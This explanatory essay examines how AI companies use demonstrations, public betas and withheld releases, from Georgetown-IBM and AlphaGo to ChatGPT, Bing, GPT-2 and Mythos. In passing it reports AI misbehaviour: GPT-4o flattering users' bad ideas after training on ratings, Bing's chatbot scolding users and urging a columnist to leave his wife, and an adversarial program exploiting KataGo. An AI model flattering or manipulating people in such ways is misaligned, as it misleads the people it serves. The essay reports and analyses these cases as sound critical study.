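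A demonstration's audience includes the company's own staff. Rosental cites Elena Simakova's 2010 study of a company launching radio tags for tracking goods. Simakova examined how the company's representatives set up a booth at a technology fair and what they had to decide to support its marketing goals. Before such a booth opens, the company has to decide which use of the product to show and who may speak about it. Marketing staff, engineers and salespeople may have held different views of the product until then, but the demonstration commits them to one.

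*Shifting in and out of context* describes a similar adjustment in publicly funded research, where a group developing automated video surveillance used theatrical methods to present its work to its funder as ready to apply. Such shows are also expensive, which limits who can make promises this way. *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (Rosental, 2019) follows the preparation of two demonstrations, one at the MIT Media Lab and one at a Silicon Valley software firm, and compares them to a mixture of theatre, advertising clip and film teaser.

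Some demonstrations persuade by shaping how people see a technology, with little attempt to prove that it works. *Stages of Technology* (Cornfeld, 2017) describes the drone ballets that the French company Parrot has staged at the CES trade show in Las Vegas since 2012. Engineers and marketers spend two or three months preparing a number in which small drones dance to music behind a red velvet curtain. Nobody needed evidence that the drones could fly, but many people knew drones mainly as weapons, and the ballet presented them as toys. Cornfeld argues that live shows of this kind help to legitimate the industry's own picture of a technology before customers can form theirs.

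### What a selected clip is worth

When a demonstration is presented as evidence, the effect of the choice of material can be calculated. Suppose one chatbot marks an essay well in 30 per cent of tries and another does so in 90 per cent. A viewer sees a clip of a good result and wants to know which chatbot produced it.

If the company made one attempt and published it whatever happened, the clip is useful, because the better chatbot was three times as likely to produce it (90 divided by 30). A viewer who first thought the two chatbots equally likely should now be 75 per cent confident that the clip shows the better one.

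If the company made ten attempts and published the best, the weaker chatbot, which fails a single attempt with probability 0.7, would fail all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. It would therefore have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one good take, while the better chatbot would produce one almost always. Because the better chatbot is only about 1.03 times as likely to produce a good take, a viewer who was 50 per cent confident that the clip showed the better chatbot should become only about 51 per cent confident after watching it.

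| What the viewer sees | Chance if the system succeeds 30% of the time | Chance if it succeeds 90% of the time | How far it favours the stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good take, the only one made | 30% | 90% | 3 to 1 |
| One good take, the best of ten | 97% | Almost 100% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Five good takes out of five made | 0.2% | 59% | 243 to 1 |

The clip looks the same in the first two rows, but the number of discarded attempts differs, and the viewer usually doesn't know that number. A company can address this by publishing every attempt. As the last row shows, publishing five attempts and discarding none gives far stronger evidence than a single beautiful take. Nine good results in ten reported attempts would still favour the stronger system by about 2,800 to 1.

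A selected clip is reasonable evidence that a task is possible, but poor evidence that a product does it reliably, which is often what the viewer wants to know. A chatbot that succeeds in only 1 per cent of attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a good take in ten, so a reliable chatbot would be about ten times as likely to produce one. With a hundred attempts the clip is weaker evidence, because the 1 per cent chatbot has a 63 per cent chance of producing a good take.

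The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard. Real demonstrators learn as they go and keep the wording that worked, so a weak system may succeed more often than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that the company selects only the take, but a company can select the task as well. If a chatbot always marks essays about *Macbeth* well and always fails on poetry, a presenter who has rehearsed will know to use *Macbeth*, and the live show will succeed every time. A live show stops the company from discarding a failed take on the day, but someone outside the company has to choose the essay to stop it from avoiding tasks that failed in rehearsal.

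### Sixty sentences, two cards and five games

Early AI demonstrations relied heavily on the choice of task. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The system had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and its makers had prepared the sentences to fit them. John Hutchins, the historian of machine translation, found that the sentences included no questions or negative statements.

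The translations were real, and the organisers disclosed the size of the vocabulary. But Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. In 1966, a committee advising the American government concluded that early translations of simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging", and funding fell sharply. Machine translation became good enough for everyday use several decades later, using quite different methods.

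In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. An IBM computer simulated it for the press and, after fifty attempts, learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

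The two cards were weak evidence for the abilities on that list, but the perceptron is an ancestor of the neural networks in today's AI systems, which do talk, see and write.

Google DeepMind's match in March 2016 was much harder to arrange in the company's favour. Its program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, call the match an AI demonstration presented as a competition, and credit it with shaping public awareness of what neural networks could do. DeepMind had already tested AlphaGo in a closed match against the European champion, Fan Hui, which AlphaGo won 5–0. But in Seoul it could not discard a game, and Lee, whom many experts expected to win, was trying to win and chose half the moves. By Collins's distinction, the match was closer to an experiment than most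 product demonstrations are.

The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a champion under tournament conditions, but not that such a program had no serious weaknesses. Lee had five games and no reason to try moves that would have been foolish against a human. Some years later, researchers trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo with a strategy that a decent amateur could beat.

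### When demonstrations go wrong

On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard with a short animation in which a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had done so in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters reported the error, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet closed almost 8 per cent lower, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

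Google could have shown any answer it liked, yet it chose one with an error, because selection removes only the errors that people recognise. This answer was fluent and suited to a child, and presumably nobody who approved it knew the history of planetary photography. This is a particular danger with language models, because their wrong answers can look as good as their right ones.

The $100 billion fall is a poor measure of the effect of Bard's error. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and many investors already feared for Google's search business. Google also held an event in Paris on 8 February that disappointed many viewers. The engineer Dmitri Brereton soon found that Microsoft's demonstration had contained several errors too, including a figure for the clothing company Gap that did not appear in the financial report Bing was summarising, but Microsoft's shares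 suffered no comparable fall. Investors seem to have treated the Bard error as confirmation of a worry they already had.

Google was embarrassed again in December 2023, this time over the editing of a video about its new model Gemini. In the video, which lasts about six minutes, a person appears to talk with Gemini while drawing a duck, hiding a ball under a cup and playing with toys. Gemini appears to watch and reply at once. Google said in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg then reported that there had been no spoken conversation. Google's staff had given the model still images from the footage along with typed instructions.

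In one scene, the person makes hand signs, and Gemini recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. Google explained in a written account that the actual request presented the three gestures together and included a hint that they were a game. The model did identify the game, and Google maintained that the answers were genuine. But viewers inferred that Gemini could follow silent movements as they happened, and nothing in the footage suggested otherwise. The National Advertising Division, a review body set up by the American advertising industry, later asked whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance, and Google removed the video from public listing on YouTube.

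The December video misled people about a product, but it was roughly right about where the technology was heading. Within about five months, companies were showing real systems with similar abilities. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated live spoken conversation with a model that could see through a phone's camera. The next day, Google showed a similar prototype in a video that it described as two parts, each filmed in a single take and in real time. This description addressed the complaint about editing but did not include the number of takes Google had filmed, so the calculation about the best of ten still applies.

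Live shows carry a more obvious risk, which is that they can fail in front of the audience. Eckel and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2019 Cybertruck presentation, when a metal ball smashed supposedly armoured glass. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained afterwards that an earlier sledgehammer blow had cracked the base of the window, and that his team should have done the two tests in the opposite order. The Royal Society's members would have found this explanation familiar, because it attributes the failure to the operator rather than the glass. Musk may have been right, but an audience can hardly judge any better from one failure than from one success.

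### Results that outsiders can check

A few recent AI demonstrations avoid most of these problems because outsiders can check the result without trusting the company or seeing how it was made.

The simplest cases involve factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take some time, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it on paper in a minute. For numbers hundreds of digits long, even large computers can fail to find the factors, while checking them still takes a fraction of a second. The RSA challenge numbers were published as tests of this kind because much online encryption relies on factoring being hard.

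*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) describes two new records. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number factored publicly had been 829 bits long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin, and on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Both worked for companies that sell the AI they used, which would normally be a reason for caution, but even a hostile critic can confirm these results by multiplying the factors.

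Difficult mathematical proofs used to be harder to check because only a few specialists could follow them. With a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because with a faulty definition the program could certify a different theorem from the one they care about, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

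In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts that on 23 November 2026 first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant of larger grids, but the proofs establish that there is no comparable way to compute the permanent, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

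If a company gave its model a thousand open problems and published a checked proof of the only one it solved, the theorem would still be true. The failed attempts do matter, however, for conclusions about the model. A reader who infers that it can solve famous problems on request needs to know how many it failed to solve, and neither the proof nor the checker includes that number.

### Who or what produced the result

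Checking a proof also doesn't establish who produced it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. Operators are rules that transform the points of a space in a regular way, and the problem is whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional space into itself. The paper gives an example of one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

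A mathematician in another country can run those checkers and be certain of the theorem, but has to take Anthropic's word for who or what wrote the proof. The same lines could have come from a person, a model, or a person who spent weeks steering a model. There may be no reason to doubt the company's account, but the evidence for it is testimony, as it was for Boyle's readers. Outsiders can't repeat the trial because the model is internal.

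The RSA factors raise the same question in a milder form. PostQuantum.com reports that the agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The factors confirm that the computation succeeded, but they don't show how much of the adaptation Devin or Claude did, how much Lu and Weis did, or how long experienced programmers would have taken without the agents.

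This became the main dispute over an enzyme announced in September 2026. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

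Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company had already said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, as The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Both sides' arguments were compatible with the enzyme system being real. If two groups found it independently, that is some evidence that it exists, although its function was still unknown in early October.

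Biologists can examine the DNA sequences and test the enzymes in a laboratory, but this would not establish how independently the agents worked. Outsiders would need records of the search: the first instructions, every later message from a person, and the times when the agents narrowed their focus. Researchers could also start new agents several times with the same instructions and no further help. If most of the runs found the same system, it would be less likely that human steering during the original search explained the result. The starting instructions might still contain a hint, so outsiders would have to read those too.

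Who gets credit for the discovery matters to Anthropic's business as well as to the Copenhagen team. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and a customer who reads about the enzyme probably cares less about bacteria than about whether 950 agents could do something similar with the customer's own data. For that customer, the demonstration is the claim about how the discovery was made, which is the part outsiders were least able to check.

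## Public betas and restricted releases

The company chooses the task in a demonstration, whereas users of a public beta choose their own tasks while also testing an unfinished product for its maker. In a restricted release, the company announces a system or a finding but gives access only to selected parties, so everyone else has to rely on their accounts. OpenAI has used both kinds of release. In 2019 it held back most of its language model GPT-2, and in 2022 it opened ChatGPT to almost anyone who registered.

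### How a public beta works

Software firms used to test a product twice before selling it. Employees tried the alpha version, then a few outside customers tried the beta. The internet made it easier to open the beta test to everyone and to change the product while people were using it. *Permanently beta* (Gina Neff and David Stark, 2004) describes internet products that never leave the test phase and extends the idea to firms, whose employees and users keep renegotiating the design. Google labelled its email service, Gmail, a beta for more than five years, until July 2009, when many millions of people already relied on it.

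Suppose a company puts a free essay marker online and calls it a beta. A teacher has little to lose by trying it. If it gives a good essay a poor mark, the label makes her less likely to feel cheated and more likely to report the mistake. A colleague finds that it also writes decent quiz questions, which the company had not thought of. Both teachers post screenshots. The quiz screenshots are free advertising, and to some extent the bad marks are too, because some readers will want to see whether the marker is really that bad. The company's engineers correct the marking and add a quiz button, and news of the update brings people back.

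In Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 interview, the head of ChatGPT says he thinks a company can't work out in advance what people will want from a language model, so it has to release one and watch how they use it. He recalls that OpenAI first tested narrower products, including a meeting bot and a coding tool, but testers kept wanting to use them for other things. ChatGPT's first users asked for a record of their past conversations, which the original version lacked. According to Rachitsky in *Inside ChatGPT*, TikTok comments became one of the team's main sources of user research early on.

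Extended use can also correct the impression a demonstration gives. McKelvey and colleagues quote Altman's remark that AI systems are "impressive but not robust" and that people admire the first demo but see the weaknesses after a hundred uses. But in the first days of a beta, nearly everyone who posts a screenshot has used the system only a few times.

Users' feedback can make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and over a weekend users posted conversations in which it praised terrible ideas, a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. The company began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to weaken the training that kept flattery in check. People often give high ratings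 to answers that agree with them.

Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, argue that such trials not only move an experiment from the laboratory into the world but also change the setting in which people live, so that society itself undergoes a test. They therefore recommend studying the changes a test causes as well as its results. After ChatGPT appeared, New York City's schools banned it, and teachers elsewhere, who had not agreed to test anything, had to ask whether their homework assignments were still useful when a machine could write essays. Marres and Stark are concerned with deliberate changes to society, and there is no sign that OpenAI set out to test schools, but its intentions made little difference to teachers in January 2023.

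Marres and Stark also observe that people can excuse an earlier misstep by calling it just a test. A company that labels its product a beta has this excuse ready from the start.

### The release of ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that could search the internet and write answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The team put a similar conversational interface on a newer language model, GPT-3.5, but few colleagues were impressed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised tools. OpenAI returned to the chatbot in November, when those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were drawing attention to AI.

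By then a much stronger model, GPT-4, was nearly ready, and some employees wanted to wait for it. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a column in which Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* explains why OpenAI didn't wait. People with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first and thought feedback on an old model could help them improve the new one. Altman and John Schulman, a co-founder, pressed for an early release. Turley remembers ten days between the decision and the launch, while Roose gives thirteen.

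Early trials gave little sign of how popular ChatGPT would become. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year to almost no interest. About 50 friends and relatives of the staff tried the prototype, and roughly one in ten used it every day, although two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In an internal poll, most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues called a guess of one million wildly optimistic. According to an account reproduced by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a betting pool on the number of users in the first week was 100,000.

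On 30 November, Altman announced ChatGPT in a short Twitter thread, describing it as "an early demo of what's possible", and OpenAI (2022) published a blog post offering it as a free "research preview" to gather feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. The first limitation OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI also warned that a small change in wording could change the answer, that the chatbot was wordy and guessed when it should have asked what the user meant, and that it sometimes followed harmful instructions. Users could report bad answers on the page and enter a contest to win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's other software.

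The post also included a few sample conversations. In one, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An older OpenAI model describes how excited he was, while ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506.

Within hours of ChatGPT's launch, users in Japan had overloaded the servers. The launch coincided with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where ChatGPT soon dominated conversation. Schulman later recalled that screenshots of the chatbot filled his Twitter feed for a time. It passed a million users in five days, and within weeks OpenAI was releasing updates in response to complaints, including complaints about long-winded answers.

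The number of people using ChatGPT two months later is less certain. *Ask Me Anything* repeats the well-known figure of 100 million by February 2023. Business Insider attributes a similar figure to the analytics firm Similarweb, which estimated the number of visitors to the website. Two people who knew the company's own figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Even at the lower figure, it was one of the fastest-growing software products ever.

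### Whether OpenAI engineered the event

Rauchfleisch and colleagues call the launch of ChatGPT a media event in Dayan and Katz's sense, "engineered to break routine, create spectacle, and invite mass participation". They describe coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms. Bareis also describes a deliberate launch, but a more reckless one, in which OpenAI knew that the chatbot made things up, released it early to secure market share, and used the public as a laboratory. OpenAI's staff remember a modest research preview whose reception astonished them. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, says in MIT Technology Review's 2023 oral history, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that they did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

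The staff have an interest in this version, since OpenAI looks more likeable if it succeeded by accident than if it gambled with the public. But the evidence from 2022 mostly supports them. The blog post and Altman's thread were as modest as the staff recall. OpenAI also had too little computing power for the number of people who came, which suggests it had not planned for mass participation. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. According to the article extracted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, staff were told not to present it as a product launch. Turley says the team meant to collect data over the holidays and then wind the service down.

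OpenAI planned several of the features that made ChatGPT spread. It made access free, let users report bad answers, and kept the chatbot open-ended after debating narrower tools. Other features resulted more from haste. The team shortened the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" the night before, and Rachitsky lists the lack of a waiting list among the accidental decisions. Turley now thinks the free access and simple interface mattered a great deal, though he says the team did not appreciate this at the time. Outside developers had been able to build on GPT-3.5 for at least six months, and any of them could have made something similar.

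A success can look more planned than it was. When OpenAI needed a subscription price in early 2023, Turley sent users a form with four standard questions taken from the top result of a Google search. He remembers seeing an article about the team's four "genius" questions.

The release of ChatGPT was much less of a media event than an Apple keynote. OpenAI announced no date in advance and held no live ceremony, so nobody could arrange to watch. The audience grew afterwards, a few friends at a time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues also call the launch a focusing event, which fits much better because such an event needs no staging. The tweets they studied show how people interpreted ChatGPT, but they can't show what OpenAI intended. McKelvey and colleagues call the release a "public media blitz", which is hard to reconcile with one blog post and one Twitter thread.

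Bareis is right about more than the staff's memories suggest. Some executives did worry about rivals, and the team had about two weeks to look for security problems it had not yet tested for. OpenAI also knew that ChatGPT would give wrong answers, since it put them first on its list of limitations. That list weakens Bareis's complaint that AI companies failed to make such limitations clear, although people who first saw ChatGPT in a screenshot may never have seen the list. His claim about market share is weaker, because the team expected to close the service after the holidays and so was unlikely to have been trying to capture a market with it. The executives may have been thinking about competitors while the team was thinking about data, and only internal records could show which mattered more.

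Modest language became more obviously strategic after ChatGPT succeeded. In December, Altman asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet saying that it had reached two million users. He also publicly called the chatbot "incredibly limited". According to Roose's sources, Altman feared that too much hype would provoke regulators and raise expectations for future releases.

### The case for iterative deployment

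When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it described the system as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". This meant releasing a system, learning from how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next one. OpenAI said earlier releases had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful answers.

OpenAI gave a fuller version of the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company reasons that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and each release gives society time to adapt. If a sudden leap were coming, it would make sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, which is how OpenAI says it treated GPT-2. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff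 and then to release. Some of the learning should therefore happen before the public is involved.

The argument is strongest for faults that are common and easy to see and fix, such as long-winded answers. It is weaker for rare faults that do serious harm, because even one occurrence may be too many. It also assumes that the company can withdraw a release. McKelvey and colleagues describe how Mistral tested a language model in 2023 by releasing it without moderation and inviting "the community" to help make it respect guardrails. People could download the model, so Mistral could publish a safer version but not recall the copies already downloaded.

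### Consent and unpaid work

Critics object that this learning exposes people to risks they never agreed to. People who register for ChatGPT accept its terms, but a teacher who marks a pupil's machine-written essay hasn't agreed to anything, nor has a person about whom the chatbot invents a scandal. Governments can sometimes object on their behalf. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI made changes before it returned.

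OpenAI could fairly answer a demand for unanimous consent by saying that no technology is released with everyone's permission, and that society can't adapt to a system it has never encountered. But this is a poor answer to people who want some public say in when a test begins and what would end it.

The other complaint is about unpaid work, since everyone who reports a bad answer helps a company improve a product it sells. For most users this doesn't seem unfair, because a complaint takes a minute and the chatbot is free. The artists who leaked public access to Sora in November 2024 had a stronger grievance. Calling themselves "PR Puppets", they complained in an open letter that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. Only a few would have their films screened, and testers needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. OpenAI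 replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback.

McKelvey and colleagues question the logic of the leak, since OpenAI could shut off access, as it did after about three hours. The approval rule may explain the leak. People in a public beta can post failures as well as successes, but Sora's testers could share only what OpenAI had approved, so their access was likely to produce mostly good publicity. The leak briefly let the public use Sora and share the results without approval. OpenAI's reply that participation was voluntary did not address the complaint about the approval rule.

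### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 shows how a product's entertaining faults can draw more attention than its uses. The company presented the chatbot on 7 February and then began admitting people from a waiting list. It later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4, which was not yet public at the time. Testers posted conversations in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user who corrected it. Then Roose published the conversation in which it urged him to leave his wife, which became the main thing many people knew about the product.

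Microsoft responded much as the theory of a beta recommends. In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a report on the first week, it wrote that testers had given a thumbs-up to 71 per cent of the chatbot's answers, but that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to repeat itself or adopt a tone its makers had not intended. It argued that the only way to improve such a product was for people to use it as the testers were doing. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions. When users provoked an earlier chatbot, Tay, into racist remarks in 2016, Microsoft withdrew it within a day, but this time the company kept the test open.

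The beta worked as a test because it exposed a serious fault, which Microsoft contained within ten days. But calling the release a beta did little to protect the company's reputation. People expect unfinished software to crash or give a wrong figure, and they forgive it. A declaration of love looks more like a glimpse of a hidden personality than a bug, so reporters had reason to treat it as a discovery. Curiosity may still have helped Microsoft. In March the company announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and that about a third of the people trying the new version had not used Bing before.

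Months earlier, in November 2022, a user had complained on a Microsoft support forum about similar behaviour from a rude chatbot named "Sidney", evidently the one that Microsoft was testing under the name Sydney. Hardly anyone noticed the complaint. The same kind of behaviour became an international story only when it appeared in a famous product and a newspaper columnist wrote about it.

### How withholding communicates

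A company can also attract attention by announcing a system and then withholding it, because many people infer that anything so closely guarded must be powerful. Reporters can't test that inference by trying the system themselves. They have only the company's examples and the accounts of people it has given access, whose role is much like that of the witnesses who vouched for Boyle's air pump experiments.

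An early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or write spam. The best-known sample of the model's writing was a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI disclosed had taken ten tries. Some newspapers reported that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Critics in the field accused OpenAI of courting headlines and of preventing other researchers from checking its work.

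OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay had helped. The delay is a less convincing explanation for the last few months, when anyone could download a comparable copy of the model. OpenAI was still right about where the technology was heading. The Verge's look back at ChatGPT's first two years listed spam, scams and college papers among the most distinctive uses.

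Anthropic had a more specific reason to withhold a model in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Software makers could use the extra time to repair flaws before attackers learned of them, whereas in 2019 there had been no practical way to prepare the whole public for fluent fake news.

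Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The first finding supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, because attackers want to exploit flaws. Defenders first have to find them, so if Mythos added little there, access to the model was worth less to them than it seemed, though a model that can exploit a flaw also helps them decide which repairs are urgent. With a lead of only seven months, other developers might soon catch up, so the restriction could only help temporarily.

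On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The two months between the announcements can reasonably be seen as a head start for defenders and a chance to prepare the safeguards. The dates are also consistent with an unusually effective advertising campaign, in which customers kept hearing about a model too powerful for them to buy and then got the chance to buy something like it.

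### Official confirmation in place of proof

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026. They announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are algorithms meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

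The public could not check these findings as it could the RSA factors, so official confirmation had to take the place of proof. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. On 2 December, before the companies said anything in public, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

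These agencies are more credible than testers chosen by a company, because they don't sell AI and they employ people who can judge the mathematics. But outsiders can't see what the agencies examined. The British agency also got its briefing from the United States, so the two confirmations may not be fully independent.

The lack of detail left people to guess which algorithms were weak, so they had reason to worry about all of them. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

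Cryptographers have ways to support a claim without revealing its content. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of a paper now and the paper later, which proves that it had the result on the earlier date. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser helped invent a more powerful method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof might be hard to construct for these findings, and the statement itself might reveal which algorithm was weak. In her response to the announcement, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (December 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others may soon find the same weaknesses, secrecy protects people only while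 they move to something safer.

### Telling caution from promotion

A company can withhold a dangerous system both to prevent harm and to gain publicity, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other. Grave warnings and large headlines do little to distinguish these motives, because they would result from either.

An announcement looks more like caution if it tells people how to protect themselves. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 alerted researchers to the problem of machine-written text, but it gave the public cause to worry and little they could do about it. The cryptography statement gave operators a reason to change their systems sooner. The companies' own earlier switch also suggests caution, because it took work that a bluff would not require, although they would have had to switch eventually.

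For Mythos, the most informative figure would be the number of serious flaws that Project Glasswing's members repaired before 9 June and would have missed with older tools. A large number would show that the delay protected people, whatever Anthropic's motives. Internal records could help clarify those motives. They would suggest caution if Anthropic had decided in advance which safeguards it needed and waited until they worked, or promotion if its marketing staff had chosen the June date before anyone knew whether the safeguards would be ready. It would also matter whether the members were free to publish disappointing results, since the Sora testers could not share even a video without approval.

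Time should help most with the cryptographic findings. Once the operators of important systems have replaced the affected algorithms, the companies will have much less reason for secrecy and can publish their mathematics for others to check. If they still refuse, it will be harder to explain their silence as caution.

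## How news organisations interpret a new AI system

A reporter introducing a new chatbot to readers may know little more about it than the company has told her. Researchers have examined thousands of news stories about AI to find out who supplies them and how they present the technology. Some of their results conflict, often because the researchers chose different outlets or counted different things.

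### From the briefing to the correction

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that marks essays. On Monday it briefs an education reporter under an embargo, a promise not to publish before an agreed time, here six o'clock on Thursday. She has three days to read the technical paper and ask questions. Her rivals have made the same promise and will all publish at six, so her editor will want her story then too. If she spent another two weeks asking teachers to test the system, her story would be more reliable, but fewer people would read it. Some embargoes also forbid reporters from showing the material to outsiders, which makes the company's claims hard to check.

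She also needs people to quote, and the company offers an executive and perhaps a head teacher from a trial school. By Thursday she may not find an independent specialist who has used the product. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), a Canadian journalist asks who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it. The maker is a reasonable source on how the marker works but a poor one on whether schools should buy it.

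At many newspapers an editor writes the headline. The same article could run under "New software marks essays in seconds", which presents the software as a tool, or "Will AI replace your child's teacher?", which presents it as a threat.

Newspapers correct a wrong price or a misspelt name, but they have nothing to correct when a prediction they reported accurately turns out to be wrong. If an executive predicts that an AI marking tool will halve teachers' workload and it doesn't, a journalist has to decide to write a new story, perhaps a year later, when no announcement prompts one. Errors that outsiders can check quickly are more likely to get a follow-up. For example, Reuters reported the Bard chatbot's mistake about a telescope within two days of Google's announcement.

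### Industry-led coverage in Britain

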